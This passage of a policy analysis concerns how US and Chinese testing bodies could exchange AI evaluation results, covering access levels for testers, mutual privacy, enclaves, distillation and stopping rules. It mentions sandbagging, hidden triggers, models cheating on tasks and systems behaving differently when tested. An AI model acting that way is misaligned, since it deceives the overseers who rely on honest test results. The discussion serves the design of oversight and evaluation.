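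The evaluators still learned a good deal. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never reached the most serious kind of attack in 41 tasks, while the best models reached it in 20 on average. Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts (95% Wilson interval: 2% to 40%). Small differences between such scores should be read with care, since CAISI had reported 21% rather than 24% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench earlier that month.

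If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, CAISI would have to do most of its testing this way. It would probably avoid using its most sensitive test items, because the company running the service could record them. The two countries would then be in more similar positions. Washington would have more reason to want Chinese results through official channels, but would be less able to check whether they were reported honestly.

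### What an official exchange would add

For now, independent testing can replace some of what American officials might request from China, but not all of it.

| Information about a Chinese model | What independent testing provides | Role left for an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities of a released open-weight model | Direct measurement with private tests | Little: testing replaces it |
| Refusals by a downloaded copy | Direct measurement | Little: testing replaces it |
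| Why a Chinese body got a different score | The American score, but not the reason for the gap | Complements testing, by comparing methods |
| Behaviour of the hosted service | Some evidence, from questions the company can see | Complements testing, by explaining the filters |
| Unreleased or fully closed models | Almost nothing | The gap stays open without one |
| Training history | Clues, but rarely proof | The gap stays open, and claims are hard to check |
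| The developer's safety work | Only its effects on the finished model | The gap stays open without one |

A Chinese official assessing the best American models would lack the information in nearly every row of the table, except for what companies and Western testing bodies publish.

American officials shouldn't give up much for a Chinese score on a model they can download. They would do better to ask about decisions that leave no clear trace in the weights. The Straits Times reported that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for additional safety testing. CAISI can test the released model, but it can't tell what worried Z.ai or what it changed. If Beijing allowed it, Z.ai could explain both in general terms without sharing any test items.

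## Granting access to models

A government can't download a closed model, so it needs help from the company that runs the model to get its own test results. This applies to a Chinese body testing the best American models and to an American body testing a Chinese model before release. The company can grant anything from ordinary customer access to access to the model's internal calculations. Deeper access makes the results more reliable, but it also reveals more to a rival.

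### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* defines three levels of access for outside testers, AL1 to AL3. Each level sets how deeply testers can access the model, what information they get about it, and the minimum time they have. The levels are meant to clarify what the EU's code of practice means by "appropriate" access, so they are designed for testers whom the company has agreed to work with.

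At AL1, testers have black-box access: they can question the model and read its outputs but can't see inside it. They also get versions that don't refuse requests, can read the model's written reasoning and switch off its filters, and have at least 20 working days for testing. The hospital evaluation could have run at this level. AL1 is enough to find obvious weaknesses and estimate roughly how much harm a model could do without safeguards. But testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they may miss a hidden trigger, and a low score may mean that they didn't find the right prompts.

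AL2 adds grey-box access. Testers can train the model further on their own data, which often brings out abilities they would miss by only asking questions. They can also see log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 45% of the time, ten attempts give an estimate with a standard error of about 16 points, while the log-probabilities can show the 45% directly. However, log-probabilities also reveal a detail of the model's design that developers usually keep secret. A model calculates its scores for tens of thousands of possible words from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and someone who collects enough scores can work out how long that list is.

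Even at AL2, testers may not notice that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. AL3 gives them a better chance because it adds white-box access, which lets them inspect and change the model's internal calculations. They also get the company's full internal test reports and more than 20 working days. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any analysis but can't copy the parameters.

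Companies have often given trusted testers less than AL1. For example, outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. A rival government is unlikely to get better access.

### What a company risks at each depth

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the risks of each kind of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, a medium rating means it clearly helps, and a low rating means it helps only indirectly. The table gives their ratings for five of the risks, with a dash where they gave none.

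| What testers can reach | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its abilities | Tampering | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Internals, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Settings, such as standing instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
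| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – |
| Computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Accidentally leaking a model can do as much damage as theft. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and its full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

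Hurel and colleagues recommend technical, procedural and contractual controls. The technical controls include environments that nothing can leave, connections limited to one agreed task, and passwords that expire automatically. The procedural ones include vetting the testers and reviewing records of their sessions. Contracts can require testers to destroy data afterwards and report any breach.

These recommendations assume that access serves a legitimate evaluation, and the study doesn't cover government evaluators. A rival government's evaluators may also be trying to steal what they are given access to, so several of the medium ratings should probably be high for them. Contracts also offer much less protection, since an American company can't do much if a Chinese ministry keeps its notes. Only controls that don't depend on the visitor's good faith still work, such as an expiring password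 or a machine with no way to copy files.

### A ladder for rivals

The three levels are too coarse for rivals because most realistic options fall within or below AL1. The host is the company or government that controls the model, and the visitor is the government that wants to test it. A more useful scale has six levels and also accounts for the visitor's secrets.

| Rung | What the host reveals | What the visitor reveals |
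|---|---|---|
| Public service | What any customer can see | Its questions, though perhaps not who is asking |
| Supervised queries | Answers from an agreed version | Every question, and the elicitation methods it uses |
| Questions run by the host | Only the answers or scores it sends back | The whole test, including the answers if the host marks it |
| Neutral intermediary | The model to the intermediary, and an agreed result to the visitor | The test to the intermediary, and perhaps only its subject to the host |
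| On-site testing | Answers, and something of how its staff work | The test, unless the host can't read the machine it runs on |
| White-box access | Potentially enough to copy the model | What it looks for inside a model, and how well it can look |

Even the lowest level of access isn't open to everyone. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the June 2026 suspension showed that the US government can cut off foreign users at very short notice. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek staff had developed ways round its access restrictions. A Chinese testing body would presumably prefer a legal route, because it couldn't openly publish results from an account it wasn't allowed to have. American testers can download most Chinese models, so they rarely need this level of access to measure ability, but it would let them check the filters on a Chinese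 company's service.

With supervised queries, the company gives named testers an account, agrees on a usage limit with them, and monitors what they do. Suppose Chinese testers run the model on 40 hospital networks they have simulated. The company can see every command the model sends and every reply, so it could reconstruct much of the test. If 30 of the networks use the same brand of scheduling software, the company could also guess that Chinese hospitals use it. The testers could hide this by adding three decoy networks for each of the original 40, but that would quadruple the cost, and the company would still have a copy of the originals.

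The host has the most control over what it reveals if it runs the questions itself. The visitor sends a test and gets back a score. This works well for a public test or a harmless stand-in, because sending it reveals nothing sensitive, but the visitor has to trust that the host used the right model and reported the result honestly. METR has accepted even less information than a score, in the form of a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A rival government would have less reason to believe such a statement. It could ask the same questions again once the model was on sale, and a large difference between the results would need explaining, though the company might have changed the model before release.

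On-site testing protects the host better than its position on the ladder suggests. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, describes auditors working inside a company's facilities under a non-disclosure agreement. If the visitors can't bring in devices or take out transcripts, they leave with only a score and whatever they remember. The host can also keep the weights on its own machines. But specialists who spend three weeks in a laboratory notice which tools its staff use and which problems they complain about. The host would learn a similar amount about the visitors. Tlaie and Farrell, who were not writing about rivals, called on-site evaluation the preferred format but currently unfeasible.

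The two countries risk different losses at each level of access. An American host worries most about Chinese companies learning from its model's answers. American visitors probably worry more about revealing their test items.

### When both sides have something to hide

Most work on secure testing focuses on protecting the company from the tester. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that testers need protection too, and use sets to define the problem.

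Let *I*<sub>M</sub> be everything the model's owner knows and *I*<sub>E</sub> everything the evaluator knows. "Knowing" here includes having things such as models and data. The owner wants to keep a part of *I*<sub>M</sub> private, called *P*<sub>M</sub>, and the evaluator needs a part of it, called *R*<sub>E</sub>. Likewise, the evaluator wants to keep *P*<sub>E</sub> private, and the owner needs *R*<sub>M</sub>, both of which are parts of *I*<sub>E</sub>. There is a mutual privacy problem when

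*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

In words, each side needs something that the other wants to hide.

In the Chinese test of an American model, the owner's secrets include the weights and the version that doesn't refuse. The testers need that version but not the weights, so the first overlap includes the version. The testers' secrets include the 40 hospital networks. The owner isn't interested in the networks themselves, but it needs to know that the testers aren't using an unrestricted model to plan a real attack. The obvious way to check is to read the testers' commands, which would reveal the networks, so the second overlap includes the networks.

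This has already limited tests between parties on good terms. When the creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3, they used only a "semi-private" set because the puzzles had to pass through the company's servers. Some companies offer not to keep a customer's data, but the customer can't easily confirm that they don't.

Testers also have reason to hide their methods. Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the pollution controls the rest of the time. An AI company could do something similar without special software, because it usually knows when testers are connected and controls the model they are using. A fixed identification code for each version would help testers refer to the same model, but they would also need proof that the code matched the model they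 were using.

One reasonable argument for letting the company watch the tests is that it could help the testers. After METR, then part of ARC, tested an early Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that companies could provide much of that help by giving testers better access and more information. Between rivals, an offer of help would also look like a request to see the test.

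### Intermediaries and sealed machines

The simplest solution is a third party that sees everything and tells each side only what both have agreed to share. In the hospital case, it would receive the American model and the Chinese test, run one on the other, and report the score of 45% to both sides. Neither side would see the other's secrets, although the score would still reveal something.

The intermediary has to run the model on its own machines, because if it sends the questions to the company's service, the company sees the test, though not who wrote it. But once the intermediary has both the weights and the test, intelligence services have a reason to break into it. The company also has to give up some control, which Bucknall and his co-authors expect to be politically difficult even without a rival involved.

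It's hard to think of a body that both governments would accept. UK AISI has the skills and already tests American models before release, but Beijing is unlikely to consider it neutral. Singapore's institute might be more acceptable, since it has led tests in Mandarin and other languages, though it belongs to the same international network as CAISI. A less ambitious arrangement, in which the intermediary writes its own test on a subject both governments have chosen, may be more practical because the visitor would have no test items to protect.

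In theory, a secure enclave could replace the intermediary. This is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The company would load its weights and the visitor would load its questions, both encrypted. Each side would check a signed statement of which program the enclave was running, and the enclave would then release only the score.

An early demonstration of this idea could run only simple benchmarks, and the testers had to see the model's architecture, though not its weights. As of January 2026, enclaves still required all parties to be online at once. The hospital evaluation would be much harder to run than a benchmark, because the simulated networks would also have to run somewhere the company couldn't watch. Hurel and colleagues also list side-channel attacks as a risk. These attacks infer secrets from things like a machine's timing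 or power use. Both governments would also have to trust the chip's maker, and Beijing might not trust an American one.

Zero-knowledge proofs solve a different part of the problem. A company could publish a digital fingerprint of its model, then prove mathematically that the model with that fingerprint produced a certain score, without showing anyone the weights. This would prevent the company from secretly swapping in a safer version. However, the designs that Bucknall and his co-authors reviewed in early 2025 let the company see the whole test. According to *Expanding External Access*, such tools must also handle very large calculations more efficiently before companies can rely on them at scale. For now, neither technology could support a serious test between rivals.

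### How much could a visitor learn by distillation?

Any level of access that lets the visitor keep the model's answers also lets it train another model on them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, an American think tank that favours tougher measures against the practice, describes four ways to do this. A developer can copy the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning, or use that model to write training examples, clean up other training data, or grade the weaker model's work.

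Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the issue, and outsiders can't check its evidence, but its figures show what it considers a large campaign. By comparison, an evaluation that asks 500 questions 10 times each produces 5,000 exchanges.

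| Company accused | Exchanges reported by Anthropic | 5,000 exchanges as a share | Evaluations needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 3.3% | 30 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 0.15% | 680 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 0.04% | 2,600 |

On these figures, one ordinary evaluation would give a rival developer very little training data. CNAS cites an estimate that the three campaigns yielded 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. At that rate, an evaluation of 5,000 exchanges would yield about 50 million to 125 million tokens, which is 1–2% of the estimated 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek used to train R1.

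Tests of agents are different, because one attempt can involve many exchanges. If each of the 400 attempts in the hospital evaluation took 100 commands, the testers would collect 40,000 exchanges, over a quarter of the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Each attempt would also be a long example of a model using tools to solve a hard problem, an ability that all but the smallest of the alleged campaigns targeted. If an agreement counts only "questions", the host could therefore give away much more than it expected.

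It's unclear how much distillation helps. CNAS argues that companies wouldn't invest so heavily in it if it didn't work, but accepts that nobody can measure the gain precisely. Measuring it would mean training a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Hurel and colleagues count distillation as model theft. Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators that it can't be used to steal a whole model. Her description seems more accurate, because the developer still needs a good model and plenty of computing power of its own. She considers other sources of Chinese progress at least as important, including the skill of Chinese researchers.

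Refusing official access wouldn't stop distillation of released models either. CNAS found that the leading reseller of access to Claude on Chinese shopping sites had completed over 50,000 transactions. An official test adds significant risk mainly when the model is unreleased or when the testers get a version without refusals that no reseller can offer.

### What caps, logs and hidden reasoning can prevent

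A cap on model use works better on official testers than on ordinary customers, because the host knows who the testers are and can give them a single account. The cap should limit tokens as well as exchanges. But a tight cap makes a low score less convincing, and it doesn't limit what companies from the visitor's country collect elsewhere.

Logs let the host look for signs of distillation. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts, aimed at a few valuable abilities and coordinated across many accounts. But a good evaluation also repeats similar prompts about a narrow subject, so the host would struggle to distinguish it from distillation by content alone. The host and visitor could agree in advance on the number of questions for each subject, and the host could investigate any departure. Logging also reveals the visitor's test to the host, and the host may notice a problem only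 after the visitor has the answers.

Hiding the model's reasoning removes some of the best training material, but the visitor can still train on its final answers and use it to grade another model's work. People can also sometimes trick a model into revealing its reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the thinking that might have led to a finished answer.

Withholding the reasoning also makes testing harder, because testers use it to tell whether a model couldn't do a task or refused to. The host could read the reasoning itself and tell the visitor how many failures were refusals. If 30 of 100 failed attempts were refusals, the visitor would know that the score understated the model's ability, without receiving any text to train on. However, the visitor would have to trust the host's count.

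### Which rungs are realistic

The two governments could use the lower levels of access now for released models, if the companies agreed and the lawyers approved. A host could run a public test and return the scores, or let a few named testers ask the model harmless questions within a token cap. American officials could learn how a closed Chinese service handles dangerous requests in English, and Chinese officials could check an American service in Mandarin. Neither government would need a private test or a version of the model with refusals removed.

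Private tests of closed models need an intermediary, as do most tests of unreleased models. On-site testing might become an alternative if the visitor brought only tasks it was willing to reveal and left with only a score. Even then, the two sides would probably need experience with simpler exchanges first.

Grey-box access is much harder to justify. It would let a rival government retrain the model or study its filters, and the more accurate evaluation would mostly benefit that government. The case for white-box access is weaker still. Its advocates assume the company can vet evaluators and hold them to a contract, so their arguments don't support giving a rival this access.

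Before asking for access, a visitor should work out the least access that would answer its question. A Chinese official who wants to know whether an American model refuses requests for malware in Mandarin can test the public service, if the company allows it. An official who wants to know whether the model could attack a hospital needs a version that doesn't refuse, and would do better to ask someone who already has that version for a result.

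## Assembling and running an exchange

Even without private tests or deep access to models, the two countries' testing bodies have enough safe material for several rounds of talks. In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander proposed a modest version for Brookings, in which technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to compare practices, not to negotiate. Each side would explain how it tests for and reduces a short list of risks: cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and unreliable AI, such as a model whose defective code causes a disaster in critical infrastructure. As in Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", neither side's measures would depend on the other's promises.

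Others want more from the talks. McGuire has written that the talks should aim for agreements that constrain AI development in China and, modestly, in the US. Triolo thinks the governments could define red lines on matters like cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both goals too ambitious for now, and they are probably right. Bessent put pre-release checks on the American agenda, but China's public summary of the dialogue didn't mention them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kyle Chan would start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to the same report.

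### A package in three rounds

The plan below illustrates what the SI Dialogue could do with items that pass the grading procedure. Neither government has proposed it.

| | Definitions round | Joint test | Results round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side gives | Its own definitions of ten terms, and a blank form for reporting a test | 30 harmless tasks, its scores and its transcripts | Whether released models crossed agreed thresholds; for unreleased models, at most a notice that it completed a test |
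| Each side learns | What the other's reports mean | How much of a gap in scores comes from the testers | Which dangers to prepare for |
| Who clears it in the US | CAISI and the agency leading the delegation | The same, with an export-control lawyer | The same, with the developer and a classification reviewer |
| Who would probably clear it in China | The testing institute and the ministry above it | The same, with a data-security review | The same, with the developer and secrecy officials |
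| What must be true before going on | Both sides fill in the form the same way for an invented test | Both can explain most of the gap, and neither has publicised the scores | Both have checked what the other learned, and still want to continue |

In the definitions round, the quickest way to find faults in the form is for both sides to fill it in for the same invented result. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks five times each and succeeds 23 times, four of them by cheating. The Americans count the cheating as success and write 46%, while the Chinese exclude it and write 38%. Neither side has made a mistake, because the form has no line for cheating. It's much better to discover this with an invented model than with a real one that someone is worried about.

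Both governments could publish everything from this round. Publication would exempt the documents from American export rules and let countries outside the talks use them.

Using a model from a third country for the joint test, such as one from the French company Mistral, would spare both governments the embarrassment of a bad result for their own industry. The tasks could include repairing a spreadsheet or planning a delivery route, in English and Mandarin. Both sides would run the same copy of the model with the same settings and give it five attempts at each of the 60 tasks. Before revealing its results, each side would send the other a digital fingerprint of the file containing them, so that neither could adjust its scores after seeing the other's.

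Suppose the American body gets 64% and the Chinese body gets 57%. If the differences between their scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the average gap is 1.96 × 20/√60, or about 5 points, so the 7-point gap probably isn't chance. Because the tasks are harmless and the settings are agreed, the two bodies can exchange complete transcripts, which they couldn't do for the hospital evaluation. When the Chinese testers mark the American transcripts by their own rules, the score falls from 64% to 59%. So 5 of the 7 points come from differences in marking, and the other 2 could easily be chance.

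The exchange should not include a run in which each side uses its own methods to get the best performance from the model, though some testers will want one. A large gap between the results would show which country is better at elicitation, and the weaker side would spend the rest of the meeting trying to find out why.

The results round needs more preparation, mainly because of the companies. Each developer should agree before the test to release the result, whatever it is, so that companies can't release only flattering ones. Some will refuse, and their models will stay out of the exchange. Notices about unreleased models should follow a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals nothing.

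None of these rounds gives either government access to the other's closed models. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and Triolo called the idea "politically radioactive" in Washington.

The definitions round and the joint test might both succeed without making anyone safer, because they would show only that two groups of testers can measure a harmless model the same way. But without knowing that, neither government would have much reason to believe what the other reported in the results round, and finding out requires little of either.

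### Reciprocity when one side knows more

Both governments say they want reciprocity. The Straits Times reported that Bessent called for "balance and reciprocity" in New York in November. At the same event, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, described a relationship based on respect, fairness and *duideng*, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). *Duideng* can mean reciprocity or equal standing, and a country may care about equal standing even when it has less to offer.

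Cai Cuihong makes the fullest Chinese case for reciprocity in the views that AI Safety in China collected in May. She argues that if either country seeks safety through a technological lead, it may make both less secure. She wants an exchange on incident reports, evaluation methods, red-teaming, deepfake detection, and ways to trace the origin of content. She would limit the talks to serious dangers so that neither side could use "AI security" as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific contact. She also wants poorer countries to have a say in the rules.

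Cai wants both sides to contribute, while MacCarthy and Schonander reject any arrangement in which one side gives something up in return for action by the other. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because MacCarthy and Schonander object to making either side's safety measures depend on the other's. An exchange can require each government to contribute something and still leave it free to ignore whatever it hears.

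An equal contribution is harder to define. Either side could pad a page count, and nobody can say exactly how much a testing method is worth. A more practical rule is for both sides to answer the same question in writing at the same time. For example, each might explain how it decides when a model has had enough attempts. If one side has no answer, it can say so and offer something on a subject it knows better. Chinese testers, for instance, might explain how they judge answers in Mandarin.

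The United States gains less than China from the results round, because CAISI can already test most Chinese models itself. China could correct the imbalance by reporting on a company's hosted service or a developer's own safety work.

The better-informed side will still give more than it gets in some rounds. That is acceptable for statistics or reporting, where both sides benefit when the other tests better. But reciprocity never justifies sharing an item that failed the grading. Swapping equally dangerous documents would leave both governments worse off, because each document could then leak from either one.

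### Who should be in the room

The only earlier intergovernmental meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly partly because of who attended. Brookings says the US sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The meeting was meant to focus on military uses of AI, but discussion drifted towards politics and trade.

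MacCarthy and Schonander feared another mismatch because of a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership committee. Bessent and He Lifeng led the September session instead. They were closer in rank, but both lead trade talks, and public accounts of the session don't name any testers.

A workable delegation for this package might have seven people: a senior official with the authority to refuse a request, four testers who have run evaluations themselves, an interpreter who knows the vocabulary, and a note-taker. The two sides should exchange names and job descriptions about a month ahead. The American lawyers need this information because a licence may depend on which institute a visitor works for. If either list has no testers, the officials can still hold a political meeting but should postpone the technical one.

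Triolo says that political seniority helps only if both sides also bring "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise". Intelligence officers make sense in talks about managing a crisis, but in an exchange on testing they would be more useful at home, reviewing documents before their government shares them. Chinese testers already have legal reasons to be careful with foreigners, and the presence of an American intelligence officer would give them another reason to be careful.

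### Written and oral exchange

Officials can grade a written answer before they send it, and both sides can check the translation. Oral answers are faster and often more informative, but a tester caught up in a technical conversation may disclose more than officials cleared, and nobody will be sure afterwards exactly what was disclosed. Outsiders also can't check what was said, just as they can't check what the leaders agreed to in the unwritten Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

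The best arrangement is to put the substance in writing and use meetings to explain it. Each side would send its questions two weeks before a meeting, bring cleared answers, and reply in writing to anything new that comes up. Officials should give urgent warnings by phone and write them up afterwards.

Even short phrases need careful translation. Bessent said "best practices" for testing, which 凤凰网 translated as *guifan*, a word that usually means norms or standards. An American might come to share practical advice and find that a Chinese official had come to negotiate rules.

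After the joint test, the testing bodies could each publish their own account on the same day, since governments don't always need a joint text. Biden and Xi did something similar in 2024, when both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander say the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of that announcement, but each had adopted the policy for its own reasons.

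### The disclosure record

Triolo told VOA that the incident channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The same is true of an exchange on testing. The running record used to guard against mosaic inference should therefore include everything a government has disclosed, including what its people said in informal conversation.

An entry should give the date, the exact version, the recipients, who cleared it and what the sharer hoped to gain. It should also include what a reader could work out by combining it with earlier entries. The example below is from an invented American record.

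| What the other side hears | How | What it can work out |
|---|---|---|
| "We make ten attempts at each task" | Reporting form | Nothing sensitive |
| "A full cyber run is 1,200 attempts" | A tester, over lunch | The cyber test has 120 tasks |
| "A third of the cyber tasks simulate power stations" | Draft answer, not yet sent | 40 tasks cover power stations |

The draft answer could reveal a weakness in the test, though it looks harmless by itself. If those 40 tasks vary as much as the hospital ones, the margin of error on that part of the test is about 11 points, so a smaller rise in a model's ability to attack power stations could easily go unnoticed. The record keeper therefore changes the answer to "some of the cyber tasks simulate industrial equipment".

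The record of what has been shared is useful only if it includes slips, such as a stray remark at lunch, so testers must be able to report their own without being punished. Otherwise they will leave out the entries that matter most. It also helps to have someone who wasn't at the meetings read the whole record before each round and try to draw conclusions from it, because the delegates will be too used to the material to notice what it reveals. That reader should also have the relevant public statements by companies and allies, such as UK AISI's reports.

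The record should include the other side's questions. Five questions in a row about how a test handles Mandarin probably mean somebody is having trouble with Mandarin, but five in a row about power stations would be a reason to stop answering.

A full record would be worth stealing because it shows what the government considers sensitive and why. It therefore has to stay at home, probably classified, while the delegates carry only the cleared answers. The two sides could keep a separate joint list with only each item's title, its date, and a line on how the recipient used it. If relations worsen, as they did after the Cox Report, officials on both sides would have an agreed account of what they exchanged.

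### When to stop

The delegations should agree on stopping rules before the definitions round, because a rule that one side invents during a dispute will look like an excuse.

| What goes wrong | How it shows | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Questions drift from method to content | "How do you mark a partial success?" becomes "Which step did the model fail at?" | Decline and record it. After a second such question, drop the subject until the next round. |
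| One side sends only published material | By the end of the joint test, it has offered nothing that the other couldn't have downloaded | Don't begin the results round. Publish material instead of meeting. |
| Results become publicity | A minister quotes a score that the two sides agreed to keep private, or uses a joint result to claim victory | Share no results for six months. Work on methods can continue. |
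| Safety becomes a bargaining chip for computer chips | One side offers or withholds an item on condition of a trade concession | Refuse the item. Suspend the exchange until both governments drop the condition in writing. |

When discussion drifts into the details of a test, the motive is often innocent, because those details interest good testers. The rule applies regardless of motive, so delegates don't have to accuse anyone of spying.

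Sending only published material can also have an innocent explanation. Chinese secrecy law is vague enough that a cautious institute might clear nothing else, and CAISI has trouble getting permission to publish its own research. The rule therefore doesn't apply in the definitions round, which is meant for exchanging published material. By the end of the joint test, though, each side should have produced scores and transcripts of its own, because a side that can't produce these won't be able to clear a sensitive result either.

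Political leaders are likely to cause the publicity problem before testers do. On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what they would be or when they would be ready, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Such an announcement does no direct harm, but it puts pressure on officials to supply the substance. Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where a half-finished joint test would be tempting to announce. The testers should refuse to give a date for their results until they can explain why the results differ.

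The AI talks are linked to trade. Global Times reported that the September consultations, which included the first AI session, also covered tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a deal in which China would get more powerful chips in return for restricting its open-source models. McGuire, who wants tighter export controls, would also keep those controls out of the AI talks.

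If notes on testing can be traded for chips, each side has a reason to hold back notes it would otherwise have shared freely. Each demands more in return for even a harmless document, and the two governments end up knowing less about each other's testing than if they had never tried to bargain. This problem remains even if, as someone could argue, chips are Washington's best leverage and China might do more about safety in exchange for them.

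A setback after a trade dispute is not always a bargaining tactic. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, including those it rents in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi still met three days later and discussed AI. If Beijing had postponed a technical meeting that week, the Americans should have asked for a new date before assuming that the delay was a bargaining tactic.

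None of these rules should stop urgent warnings. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the two sides commit to contacting each other between meetings when something extraordinary happens. That commitment should hold even if the exchange is suspended, because hospitals with vulnerable software can't wait for it to resume.
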